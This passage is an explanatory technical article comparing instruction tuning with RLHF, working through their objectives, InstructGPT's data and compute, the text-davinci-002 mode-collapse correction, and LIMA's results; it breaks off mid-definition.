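# Comparing instruction tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback

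## What instruction tuning and RLHF are

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways of training a language model to act as an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In RLHF, the model produces answers and a second model, trained on human preferences, scores them. Developers usually apply instruction tuning first and then RLHF, which makes the two hard to compare because the finished assistant reflects both.

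### Base models and instruction tuning

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to act as an assistant. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large collection of documents, so a base model continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then drifted to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in an internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, answered in two sentences and stopped. Tülu 3 had been through several kinds of training, so the contrast is evidence about post-training as a whole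 (everything developers do to a base model to shape its behaviour) rather than any one method.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls the underlying problem an objective mismatch. Pretraining optimises a model to capture the statistics of text, but users want it to carry out tasks, and nobody can write "be funny" or "summarise this well" as a formula to optimise.

Instruction tuning gets around this by example. A dataset pairs prompts $x$ with target answers $y$, which people or other models have written, and training raises the probability of each target. The general name for this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT); instruction tuning is its most common use in assistants. The loss, the quantity that training makes smaller, is the negative log-probability of the target answer's tokens:

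$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, and each term is the probability it gives to the next token of the target, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. A token that the model predicts with certainty adds nothing to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

This loss is the same as in pretraining, but computed on different data, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains. Unlike in pretraining, developers wrap each example in a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark the user's and the assistant's turns. They also leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers rather than user questions.

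The SFT loss has no term for bad answers. A dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one both lose probability only because the target gains it. The loss also doesn't specify why the target is good. Chaudhari and colleagues note that SFT on good summaries trains a model to imitate them without ever defining what a good summary is.

### The two steps of RLHF

RLHF is meant to infer that missing criterion from people's choices. The standard method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. After SFT, the researchers trained a reward model and then used it to train the assistant.

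To build the reward model, people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of pairwise contests, assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

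Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. The reward model is a neural network that outputs $r$, and training fits it to the recorded choices by minimising

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. Adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that it also doesn't change the model that RLHF would ideally produce.

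The reinforcement learning step then looks for the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of answers sampled from the model under training. The second is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which in InstructGPT was the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the log of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues optimised this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely in small, bounded steps.

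The penalty is there because a reward model is trustworthy only near the kind of answer it was fitted to. There is also a more basic reason. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the penalty the best possible model would give only the top-scoring answer, every time, even if the reward were perfect. With the penalty, the optimum has a simple form:

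$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products, so that the results add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. For each prompt, the objective equals $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^*$. Only the divergence depends on the weights, and it is smallest, at zero, when the two models are the same. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

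### Two answers, worked through

Suppose a reference model answers a prompt with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. B's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Only the gap in reward matters, so we can set A's reward to 0. B's weight becomes $0.2 \times e^{2} \approx 1.48$ and A's stays at 0.8, so B's new probability is $1.48 / 2.28$, or about 0.65.

| Probability of B | Average reward | Penalty | Objective |
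|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (no change) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.65 (optimum) | 0.649 | 0.237 | 0.412 |
| 1.00 (always B) | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.195 |

Under the RLHF objective, always giving the better answer, B, scores slightly worse than not training at all. SFT on B alone does not discourage this. Its loss falls from 1.61 when B's probability is 0.2 to 0.43 when it is 0.65, and keeps falling until the probability reaches 1.

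The difference between 0.65 and 1 depends on the strength of the penalty and the proportions in the training data. The penalty, rather than the use of a reward, holds RLHF's optimum at 0.65. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that optimum also gives B more than 99.9% of the time. SFT copies the proportions in its data, so a dataset with B as the target in 65 cases out of 100 would also bring the model to 0.65. The finished model alone would therefore not show which method had produced it.

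SFT can teach answers that the model would almost never give, whereas RLHF reweights answers that it already gives. Suppose the reference model would give an answer C once in a million tries, and C's reward is also 1 higher than that of the alternative. The RLHF optimum multiplies C's odds by the same 7.4, which leaves its probability below one in a hundred thousand. To reach even odds, C would need a reward lead of about 6.9, which in Bradley-Terry terms means that people prefer it 99.9% of the time. Even then, PPO would have difficulty finding C, because it scores only answers that the model samples, and C turns up once in a million samples. In SFT, someone writes C as a target answer, and training lowers its loss from an initial 13.8.

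That describes an ideal optimum, which real training follows only loosely. A three-hundred-word answer may be extremely unlikely as a whole even though none of its tokens is unusual. A network also shares its weights across prompts, so rewarding a habit on one prompt can spread it to prompts where it was rare. The penalty may also matter less than the formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

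### On-policy data, DPO and RLVR

On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, rather than written by people or another model. PPO trains on such data and ordinary SFT does not, so the two methods differ in where their answers come from as well as in how they weight them. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes every method's update in terms of a source of answers and a coefficient that sets how strongly the update pushes each token. For SFT, the source is a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. For RLHF, the source is the model itself and the coefficient is the reward minus the penalty. A negative coefficient pushes the model away from an answer.

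Another combination is rejection fine-tuning, in which developers sample answers from the SFT model, throw out the wrong ones, and run the ordinary SFT loss on the rest. An improved version keeps sampling new answers from the current model during training. This combines imitation with on-policy data, which is one reason researchers still argue over how much of reinforcement learning's effect comes from the reward and how much from the data.

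Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by turning the formula for the optimum around. If $\pi^*$ is the best model for some reward, then the reward must be $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term drops out of the Bradley-Terry gap, which leaves a loss without any separate reward. Let $\rho_w$ be the probability that the model under training gives to the preferred answer, divided by the reference model's probability for it, and let $\rho_l$ be the same ratio for the rejected answer. Then

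$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big)$$

The two-answer example confirms it. B went from 0.2 to 0.649 and A from 0.8 to 0.351. Putting those four numbers into the bracket gives back a reward gap of 1.

DPO learns from human preferences but uses no reward model or reinforcement learning, so it is not RLHF in the strict sense. The term is used loosely, however, and Wang and colleagues include DPO under it. The distinction matters for comparisons because DPO in its original form also lacks on-policy data. *3D-Properties* (2024) classifies it as off-policy because its preference pairs came from an existing dataset, not from the model being trained. Later variants sample new pairs during training.

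In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the RLHF objective, including the penalty, but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one; for an instruction with a constraint, it tests whether the text obeys the constraint. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned none. RLVR is reinforcement learning, usually on-policy, but it is not RLHF because it uses no human preferences. The distinction has since become less clear. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies "semi-verifiable" rewards, where a judge decides whether an answer meets each item on a written list of criteria, which requires some of the same judgments a reward model makes.

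### What "SFT versus RLHF" can mean

Comparing SFT with RLHF can mean asking either of two questions. The sequential question is what RLHF adds to a model that has already had SFT. Researchers answer it by comparing an SFT checkpoint (a model's weights saved at one point in training) with the RLHF checkpoint trained from it. The parallel question is how the two methods differ when applied separately to the same starting checkpoint, which requires a training run for each.

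The answers can point in opposite directions. Suppose that the base model in the example gave B only 1% of the time. SFT on data in which B is the target one time in five raises that to 20%, and RLHF then raises it to 65%. In sequence, RLHF appears to have the stronger influence, with a gain of 45 percentage points against SFT's 19. But if RLHF is run directly on the base model, with the same reward and the same $\beta$, B rises from 1% to only about 7%, so in parallel SFT has the larger effect. The results differ because the same reward model multiplies the probabilities of a different reference model in each case.

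Most of the evidence comes from using the two methods in sequence, because that is how developers work. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that the methods usually run one after the other and that the field lacks a systematic comparison. RLHF is also difficult to apply directly to a base model. Such a model may answer a question with more questions, which gives a reward model little to choose between, and Lambert writes that effective RLHF needs a strong starting point. Skipping SFT is still possible. Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, where reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model produced long chains of reasoning without any supervised examples of reasoning. That training rewarded verifiably correct answers, so the result supports the parallel design but provides little evidence about learning from human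 preferences.

### Representations and how to test for them

The discussion so far concerns outputs. Some comparisons of SFT and RLHF also try to determine whether the models' internal computations differ, since two checkpoints could compute the same answers differently or reach different answers in nearly the same way.

For every token a language model processes, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. A representation is the pattern of activations that encodes something about the model's input or its next output, such as that a statement is false or that the next word should be "Paris". Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to what they are studying.

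A linear probe tests whether a model's activations contain particular information. The researcher runs the model on, for instance, several thousand true and false statements, records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from a weighted sum of those activations. If the classifier does well on statements it was not fitted to, that layer carries the distinction in an easily readable form. This does not show that the model uses the distinction. A probe can also pick up something correlated with the label, such as topic or sentence length, so a careful test includes statements on new subjects.

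Steering tests whether a direction in a model's activations affects its output. A common method is to subtract the average activation over false statements from the average over true ones and use the difference as the direction. The researcher then adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model is writing and checks whether the output changes as predicted. If it does, the direction can influence behaviour. However, a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model, so the result means little without a comparison against random directions of the same size.

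Activation patching uses the model's own activations instead of an artificial push. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They then copy the activations at a chosen layer and token from the France run into the Italy run and measure how far the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this across layers and tokens shows which ones carry the information that determines the answer.

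All of these tests extend to pairs of checkpoints. A probe fitted on the SFT checkpoint can be applied unchanged to the RLHF checkpoint trained from it. If its accuracy holds, reinforcement learning probably left the representation in roughly the same direction. If its accuracy drops but a new probe fitted on the RLHF checkpoint does well, the information is still there in a different direction. There is a case for saying that RLHF removed the information, or at least hid it from a linear test, only if the new probe also fails.

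## Order, data and compute in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. At each size they compared GPT-3, an SFT model, a PPO model, and a PPO model that also kept training on pretraining text, called PPO-ptx. In the paper, "InstructGPT" usually refers to PPO-ptx. The SFT model differs from both PPO models in training method, but also in prompts, human labels, compute and starting checkpoint, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the method.

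### Where the data came from

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It screened candidates on how well they spotted sensitive content and how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers'. At first the contractors wrote the prompts as well as the answers, because customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3. OpenAI trained a supervised model on this early data and released it in early 2021. The requests customers typed into that model's test page became the main source of prompts for the later stages.

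| Dataset | Training prompts | From contractors | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

An example answer gives the model the most information per prompt because it specifies every token the model should produce. The answers were mostly short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers'. The 11,295 training items also came from a smaller number of distinct instructions, because contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers turned it into several items by changing which examples appeared in the prompt.

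For the reward model, a labeller read several answers to the same prompt, graded each from 1 to 7 and then ranked them. Four answers give 6 pairs to compare, and nine give 36. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one pass through the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs in the same batch fixed this.

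A ranking contains much less information than the number of pairs suggests. There are 24 ways to order four answers, so a full ordering carries at most 4.6 bits; for nine answers the limit is 18.5 bits. Labellers also agreed only about 73% of the time. A ranking can show that one answer is better than another, but unlike a written example, it cannot supply an answer better than all of them. Its advantage is that it covers mistakes made by models close to the one in training, since most of the answers came from supervised models and some from earlier PPO models.

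The PPO prompts had no human labels at all and carried information only about what customers ask for.

This division of the data gave PPO an advantage unrelated to reinforcement learning, because the PPO prompts were much more like the test prompts than the SFT prompts were. Contractors wrote 89% of the SFT prompts, whereas all the PPO and test prompts came from customers (different ones for each set). SFT prompts averaged 408 tokens, PPO prompts 166 and test prompts 115.

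### What PPO started from

The researchers trained the SFT model used in the paper's comparisons for 16 passes over the example answers. Its loss on held-out examples rose after the first pass, a normal sign of overfitting, but its reward-model scores and human ratings kept improving. They chose the final version by reward-model score. Because the reward model was trained on human rankings, those rankings also influenced the SFT model, but only through the choice of checkpoint.

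Ouyang and colleagues started PPO from a separate checkpoint, not from the SFT model. They made this checkpoint by training GPT-3 on the example answers for two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The published comparison of the SFT and PPO models is therefore not quite a comparison of successive training stages.

The choice of starting checkpoint probably matters little for human ratings. The researchers tried starting PPO from checkpoints trained with one or two passes and different amounts of pretraining text, and its performance did not seem sensitive to the choice. It would matter more when comparing the weights or activations of the SFT and PPO models, since the difference between them would include 14 extra passes of SFT as well as the effect of PPO.

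Each PPO model generated 256,000 answers in training from its starting checkpoint, about eight per prompt. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the answers for PPO models of every size. The researchers had tried a reward model with 175 billion parameters but found its training unstable.

### Why they mixed in pretraining text

PPO on customers' prompts made the models worse at several standard language tasks. To counter this, PPO-ptx also trained the model on eight examples of ordinary pretraining text for every answer scored during PPO, using the usual next-token loss. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD v2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and higher scores are better throughout.

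| Model | SQuAD v2 (F1) | DROP (F1) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 69.8 | 35.3 | 39.9 |
| SFT | 65.9 | 35.9 | 35.1 |
| PPO | 52.0 | 27.8 | 26.6 |
| PPO-ptx | 69.9 | 33.3 | 36.8 |

RLHF appears to lower the SQuAD score by 14 points when SFT is compared with PPO, but to raise it by 4 when SFT is compared with PPO-ptx. The sign changes because PPO-ptx was also trained on a large amount of pretraining text during reinforcement learning, while the SFT model was trained on none after pretraining. Measuring the effect of RLHF on reading comprehension would also require an SFT model trained with a similar share of pretraining text mixed in.

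A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore scores on SQuAD and DROP, even when the researchers raised it to 100 times its default strength on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured it against the original GPT-3. The reward also fell sharply. One likely reason the scores did not fully recover is that the penalty compares the models only on answers to customers' prompts, so it does not directly limit how the model changes on other inputs.

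### Counting operations per token

Ouyang and colleagues report that training the 175-billion-parameter SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute and training PPO-ptx took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for one day, or about $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. SFT therefore used 0.13% as much compute as pretraining, and PPO-ptx used 1.6%, about twelve times as much as SFT.

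Some of that difference arises because PPO does more computation per token. In a forward pass, a network computes its predictions, using each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a network with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. SFT therefore takes about $6N$ operations per token in total.

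PPO runs four networks. Besides the assistant, the reference model and the reward model, it uses a value model, which predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. The update can then favour answers that did better than expected. If all four networks have $N$ parameters and PPO makes one pass over each batch of answers, the costs are:

| Step | Four equal networks | InstructGPT at 175B (billions of operations) |
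|---|---|---|
| Assistant writes the answer | $2N$ | 350 |
| Reference model computes its probabilities | $2N$ | 350 |
| Reward model scores the answer | $2N$ | 12 |
| Value model predicts the reward | $2N$ | 12 |
| Assistant's update | $6N$ | 1,050 |
| Value model's update | $6N$ | 36 |
| **PPO total per token** | $20N$ | **1,810** |
| **SFT total per token** | $6N$ | **1,050** |

When the networks are the same size, PPO uses more than three times as much compute per token as SFT, so a comparison can hold either tokens or compute equal, but not both. With equal compute, PPO trains on three tokens for every ten that SFT trains on.

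InstructGPT's reward and value models had 6 billion parameters each. They added very little to the compute needed to train the 175-billion-parameter assistant, for which PPO used only about 1.7 times as much compute per token as SFT. For the 1.3-billion-parameter assistant, the same two models accounted for most of the compute, and the ratio was more than nine. These rough estimates leave out the compute used for attention, which grows with the length of the text.

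### What the 60 petaflop/s-days paid for

The same rule comes close to the published totals if each training sequence is counted as 2,000 tokens, roughly the longest the models could handle. For SFT, 16 passes over 12,725 examples give 4.9 petaflop/s-days. For PPO-ptx, the 256,000 answers give about 11, and the two million examples of pretraining text give about 50.

On this estimate, around five-sixths of the compute for InstructGPT's "RLHF" stage went on predicting ordinary text. The whole stage took about twelve times as much compute as SFT, but the reinforcement learning itself took only about twice as much. That count overstates both, since the average SFT example was only about 450 tokens long with its prompt, and PPO answers could not exceed 1,000 tokens.

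Training the reward model took a small amount of additional compute, less than 0.3 petaflop/s-days by the same arithmetic, even if every prompt came with nine answers. The team also searched for good settings, trying five learning rates for SFT at the largest size and two for PPO.

The compute figures also exclude the cost of the human labour needed to collect labels, as Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models*, and this is the larger omission. Contractors wrote answers for 12,725 training prompts, then read and ranked somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000 model answers for the reward model. Someone with a fixed budget would need to know how many written examples the money spent on ranking could have bought instead, which cannot be worked out from the compute figures.

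### What people preferred

In the main evaluation, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time (±2 points). PPO without the pretraining mix did about as well, so the extra pretraining text doesn't explain that preference. Labellers also preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

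A well-chosen prompt with worked examples considerably narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, which won 71% of the time (±4 points) against the prompted model. That is no higher than InstructGPT's win rate against the SFT model, although the paper ranks SFT above the prompted GPT-3.

The people who judged the models had also supplied the training data, so InstructGPT might have learned their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked this by hiring labellers who had produced no training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. InstructGPT also won despite a change in the labelling instructions, which told labellers to put helpfulness first when they made the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

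The result is good evidence that adding this RLHF stage to this SFT recipe produced answers people liked better, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was the reason. The PPO model also benefited from rankings for 33,207 prompts and from training on customers' requests, and the paper includes no SFT model trained with an equal amount of new human work on those requests.

### The FLAN and T0 baselines

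The paper also makes a comparison that looks like instruction tuning against RLHF. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language-processing datasets, such as question answering and classification, with written instructions added to each task. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. They used the reward model to pick the best checkpoint, which in both cases had seen 896,000 examples. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

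The comparisons with the FLAN and T0 models change the prompts and answers along with the training method. Those models trained largely on classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

OpenAI's own SFT model helps to separate the two effects. It used the same base model and the same kind of loss as the FLAN and T0 models, but different data. Against this SFT model, the T0 model won only 26.8% of the time and the FLAN model 29.8%. The Bradley-Terry model turns these win rates into score gaps:

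| Change | Win rate of the better model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| T0 data to OpenAI's SFT data | 73.2% | 1.00 |
| FLAN data to OpenAI's SFT data | 70.2% | 0.86 |
| SFT to InstructGPT | 73.4% | 1.01 |

Changing the instruction data made about as much difference as adding the RLHF stage. The gaps are only approximate, since together they imply that InstructGPT should beat the T0 model 88% of the time, and the measured figure was 79%. But roughly half of InstructGPT's lead over the FLAN and T0 models seems to come from the data, so it would be a mistake to quote 78% or 79% as the advantage of RLHF over instruction tuning.

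### How the proportions have changed

Newer pipelines differ greatly from this recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose reasoning version goes through SFT, DPO and then RLVR. The SFT stage has also grown. Lambert's *Lecture 2*, slides from his course on post-training, puts its dataset at about 20 billion tokens, compared with less than 6 million for InstructGPT's example answers and their prompts. Developers now mostly use models to write the answers, which makes datasets of this size affordable.

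The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown relative to pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, one SFT run used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours. After the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. This extension took about 113,000 GPU-hours, roughly 12% of the GPU-hours spent on the main pretraining run. In InstructGPT, the whole PPO-ptx stage, most of it ordinary text prediction, took 1.6% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because GPU-hours include idle time.

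The distinction between base and SFT models has also become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning in a late phase of Olmo 3's pretraining, to prepare the model for later training. Comparing the base model with the SFT checkpoint therefore measures the effect of adding more instruction data, rather than of introducing it.

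## Misleading comparisons between finished models

Ouyang and colleagues documented each stage of InstructGPT's training, so readers can work out how its SFT and PPO models differed. Developers often disclose much less about the models they release, and several researchers have guessed the training method from a finished model's behaviour or treated all training after pretraining as RLHF.

### The case of text-davinci-002

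In January 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service outside developers use to access its models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), by Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, announced the change and described RLHF as the core technique. A footnote added that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different training method", which OpenAI would describe later.

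Many users missed the footnote, including janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture. In November 2022 janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, originally titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". The post described mode collapse, meaning a drastic bias towards particular answers, in text-davinci-002, one of the deployed models.

When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97. The original GPT-3 base model, davinci, spread its guesses fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

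janus also tested whether the model was just sampling at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model picks a token. Raising it to 1.4 changed little, and at 1.9 the text turned to nonsense before the stock answer gave way. The arithmetic explains why. At temperature 1.9, a token that leads its nearest rival by 1,000 to 1 still leads by 38 to 1, while thousands of absurd tokens also gain probability. When janus edited an answer partway through and let the model continue, it often returned to the same closing sentence.

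Later that month, janus retitled the post and published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), after several credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI's index of its models, reproduced in *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), confirmed this. OpenAI had used a method it called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that labellers rated 7 out of 7. The index listed PPO only for the next model, text-davinci-003.

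### How close FeedME is to RLHF

FeedME involves no reinforcement learning, but it does use human judgements of model answers. Suppose $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the candidate answers and $q(y \mid x)$ is the chance that a labeller gives answer $y$ full marks. The answers that pass the filter then follow the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, q(y \mid x)$$

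This is the formula for RLHF's optimum with $q$ in place of $\exp(r/\beta)$. In the earlier example, the reference model gave B 20% of the time. If labellers gave full marks to B 7.4 times as often as to A, B would make up 65% of the kept answers, and SFT on those answers would have the same optimum as RLHF.

In a reply to the correction, a reader quoted Leike as saying that the candidates came from "a mix of previously trained models". Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained those models. If some had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned from them a narrowness that RLHF created. The correction therefore removes the evidence against RLHF but doesn't rule out RLHF as the cause.

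### What survived the correction

In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, also from Conjecture, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. Its answers did not collapse to 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than the fine-tuned models'.

The number result for text-davinci-002 itself still stands, despite a second mistake in the original comparison, which used the wrong base model. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, a model trained on text and code, and not on davinci. In a footnote, janus had already suspected this and noted that code-davinci-002's random numbers were usually very similar to davinci's. Text-davinci-002's preference for 97 therefore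 probably arose in fine-tuning.

The retest gave less support to another of janus's examples, in which text-davinci-002 kept ending a story, written in the style of the web forum 4chan, with the narrator walking out. Because the story was so unlike an instruction, janus took this as a sign that the narrowness had spread beyond the training data. But the narrator also left in six of davinci's ten completions. The retest used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's output less varied, but the result still shows that the ending needed no fine-tuning.

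The post also described two models that had in fact been optimised against a reward model. One was an OpenAI summariser that, when over-optimised, wrote every summary to the same template, with recurring misspellings. The other, which janus knew only from an anecdote by the researcher Paul Christiano, turned every story into one about a wedding party. These examples show that excessive optimisation against a reward can narrow a model's output, but they don't show that ordinary RLHF narrows it more than SFT does.

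The retest didn't settle that question either. One commenter found text-davinci-003's poetry far more uniform than text-davinci-002's, and pointed out that measuring diversity one token at a time can miss this, because stories that all end in a wedding may still differ in every sentence. Later studies measured diversity after each training stage in models whose training was known.

OpenAI's index listed text-davinci-002 as trained with SFT and text-davinci-003 as trained with RLHF, but the company had not published the training data for either model, so nobody outside it could tell whether RLHF was the only change. Ye and colleagues tested both on language-understanding tasks and concluded that RLHF made answers more human-like without much improving performance. Some of the differences were also small. On one test of 331 examples from laptop reviews, text-davinci-003 scored 83.8% to text-davinci-002's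 86.4%, a gap of about eight or nine examples. With three worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 scored slightly higher than text-davinci-002.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) set out to show how little training a good assistant needs. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples (about 750,000 tokens), without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They selected 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the last 50 from an existing instruction dataset.

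Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts and could declare a tie.

| Compared with | Base model | Post-training | LIMA preferred or tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 | PPO on human preferences | 65% |
| Bard | Google's PaLM | Not specified | 58% |
| Claude | Anthropic model, 52 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | 46% |
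| GPT-4 | OpenAI model of undisclosed size | RLHF | 43% |

LIMA's rates of 43% against GPT-4 and 65% against text-davinci-003 include ties, so they are not win rates. People strictly preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases and text-davinci-003's in 35%.

LIMA's result against text-davinci-003 was surprising in 2023 because people generally regarded RLHF as the better method. But the two models also differed in base model, pretraining data, fine-tuning data and probably size. Ye and colleagues give 175 billion parameters for davinci but no figure for code-davinci-002. The test prompts may also have helped LIMA, because members of the research team wrote 230 of them and other members wrote 200 of the training prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the two groups led to some shared assumptions.

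The best-controlled comparison in the study is between LIMA and a model fine-tuned from the same LLaMA base, by the same method, on the 52,000 examples of Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. Neither model was trained with RLHF. Despite these similarities, LIMA beat the Alpaca-trained model by more than it beat text-davinci-003. Smaller experiments on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave further evidence that data matters. Between two sets of 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, the one filtered for quality and style raised the average helpfulness grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

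LIMA is good evidence that a strong base model and carefully chosen examples can compete with a product trained with RLHF. Measuring how much RLHF adds would have required applying it to LIMA and comparing the two versions.

### Is alignment superficial?

Zhou and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use when interacting with users. OpenAI had suggested something similar in 2022, when it described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had.

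In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) object that LIMA and the work that followed it mainly tested chat, where a change of style can help a lot. A model may need far more training to improve at mathematics or multi-step reasoning. They and Lambert found that performance on many tasks keeps rising well beyond a small number of examples, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete.

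Part of the disagreement is over what "knowledge" and "superficial" mean. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given level of performance. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

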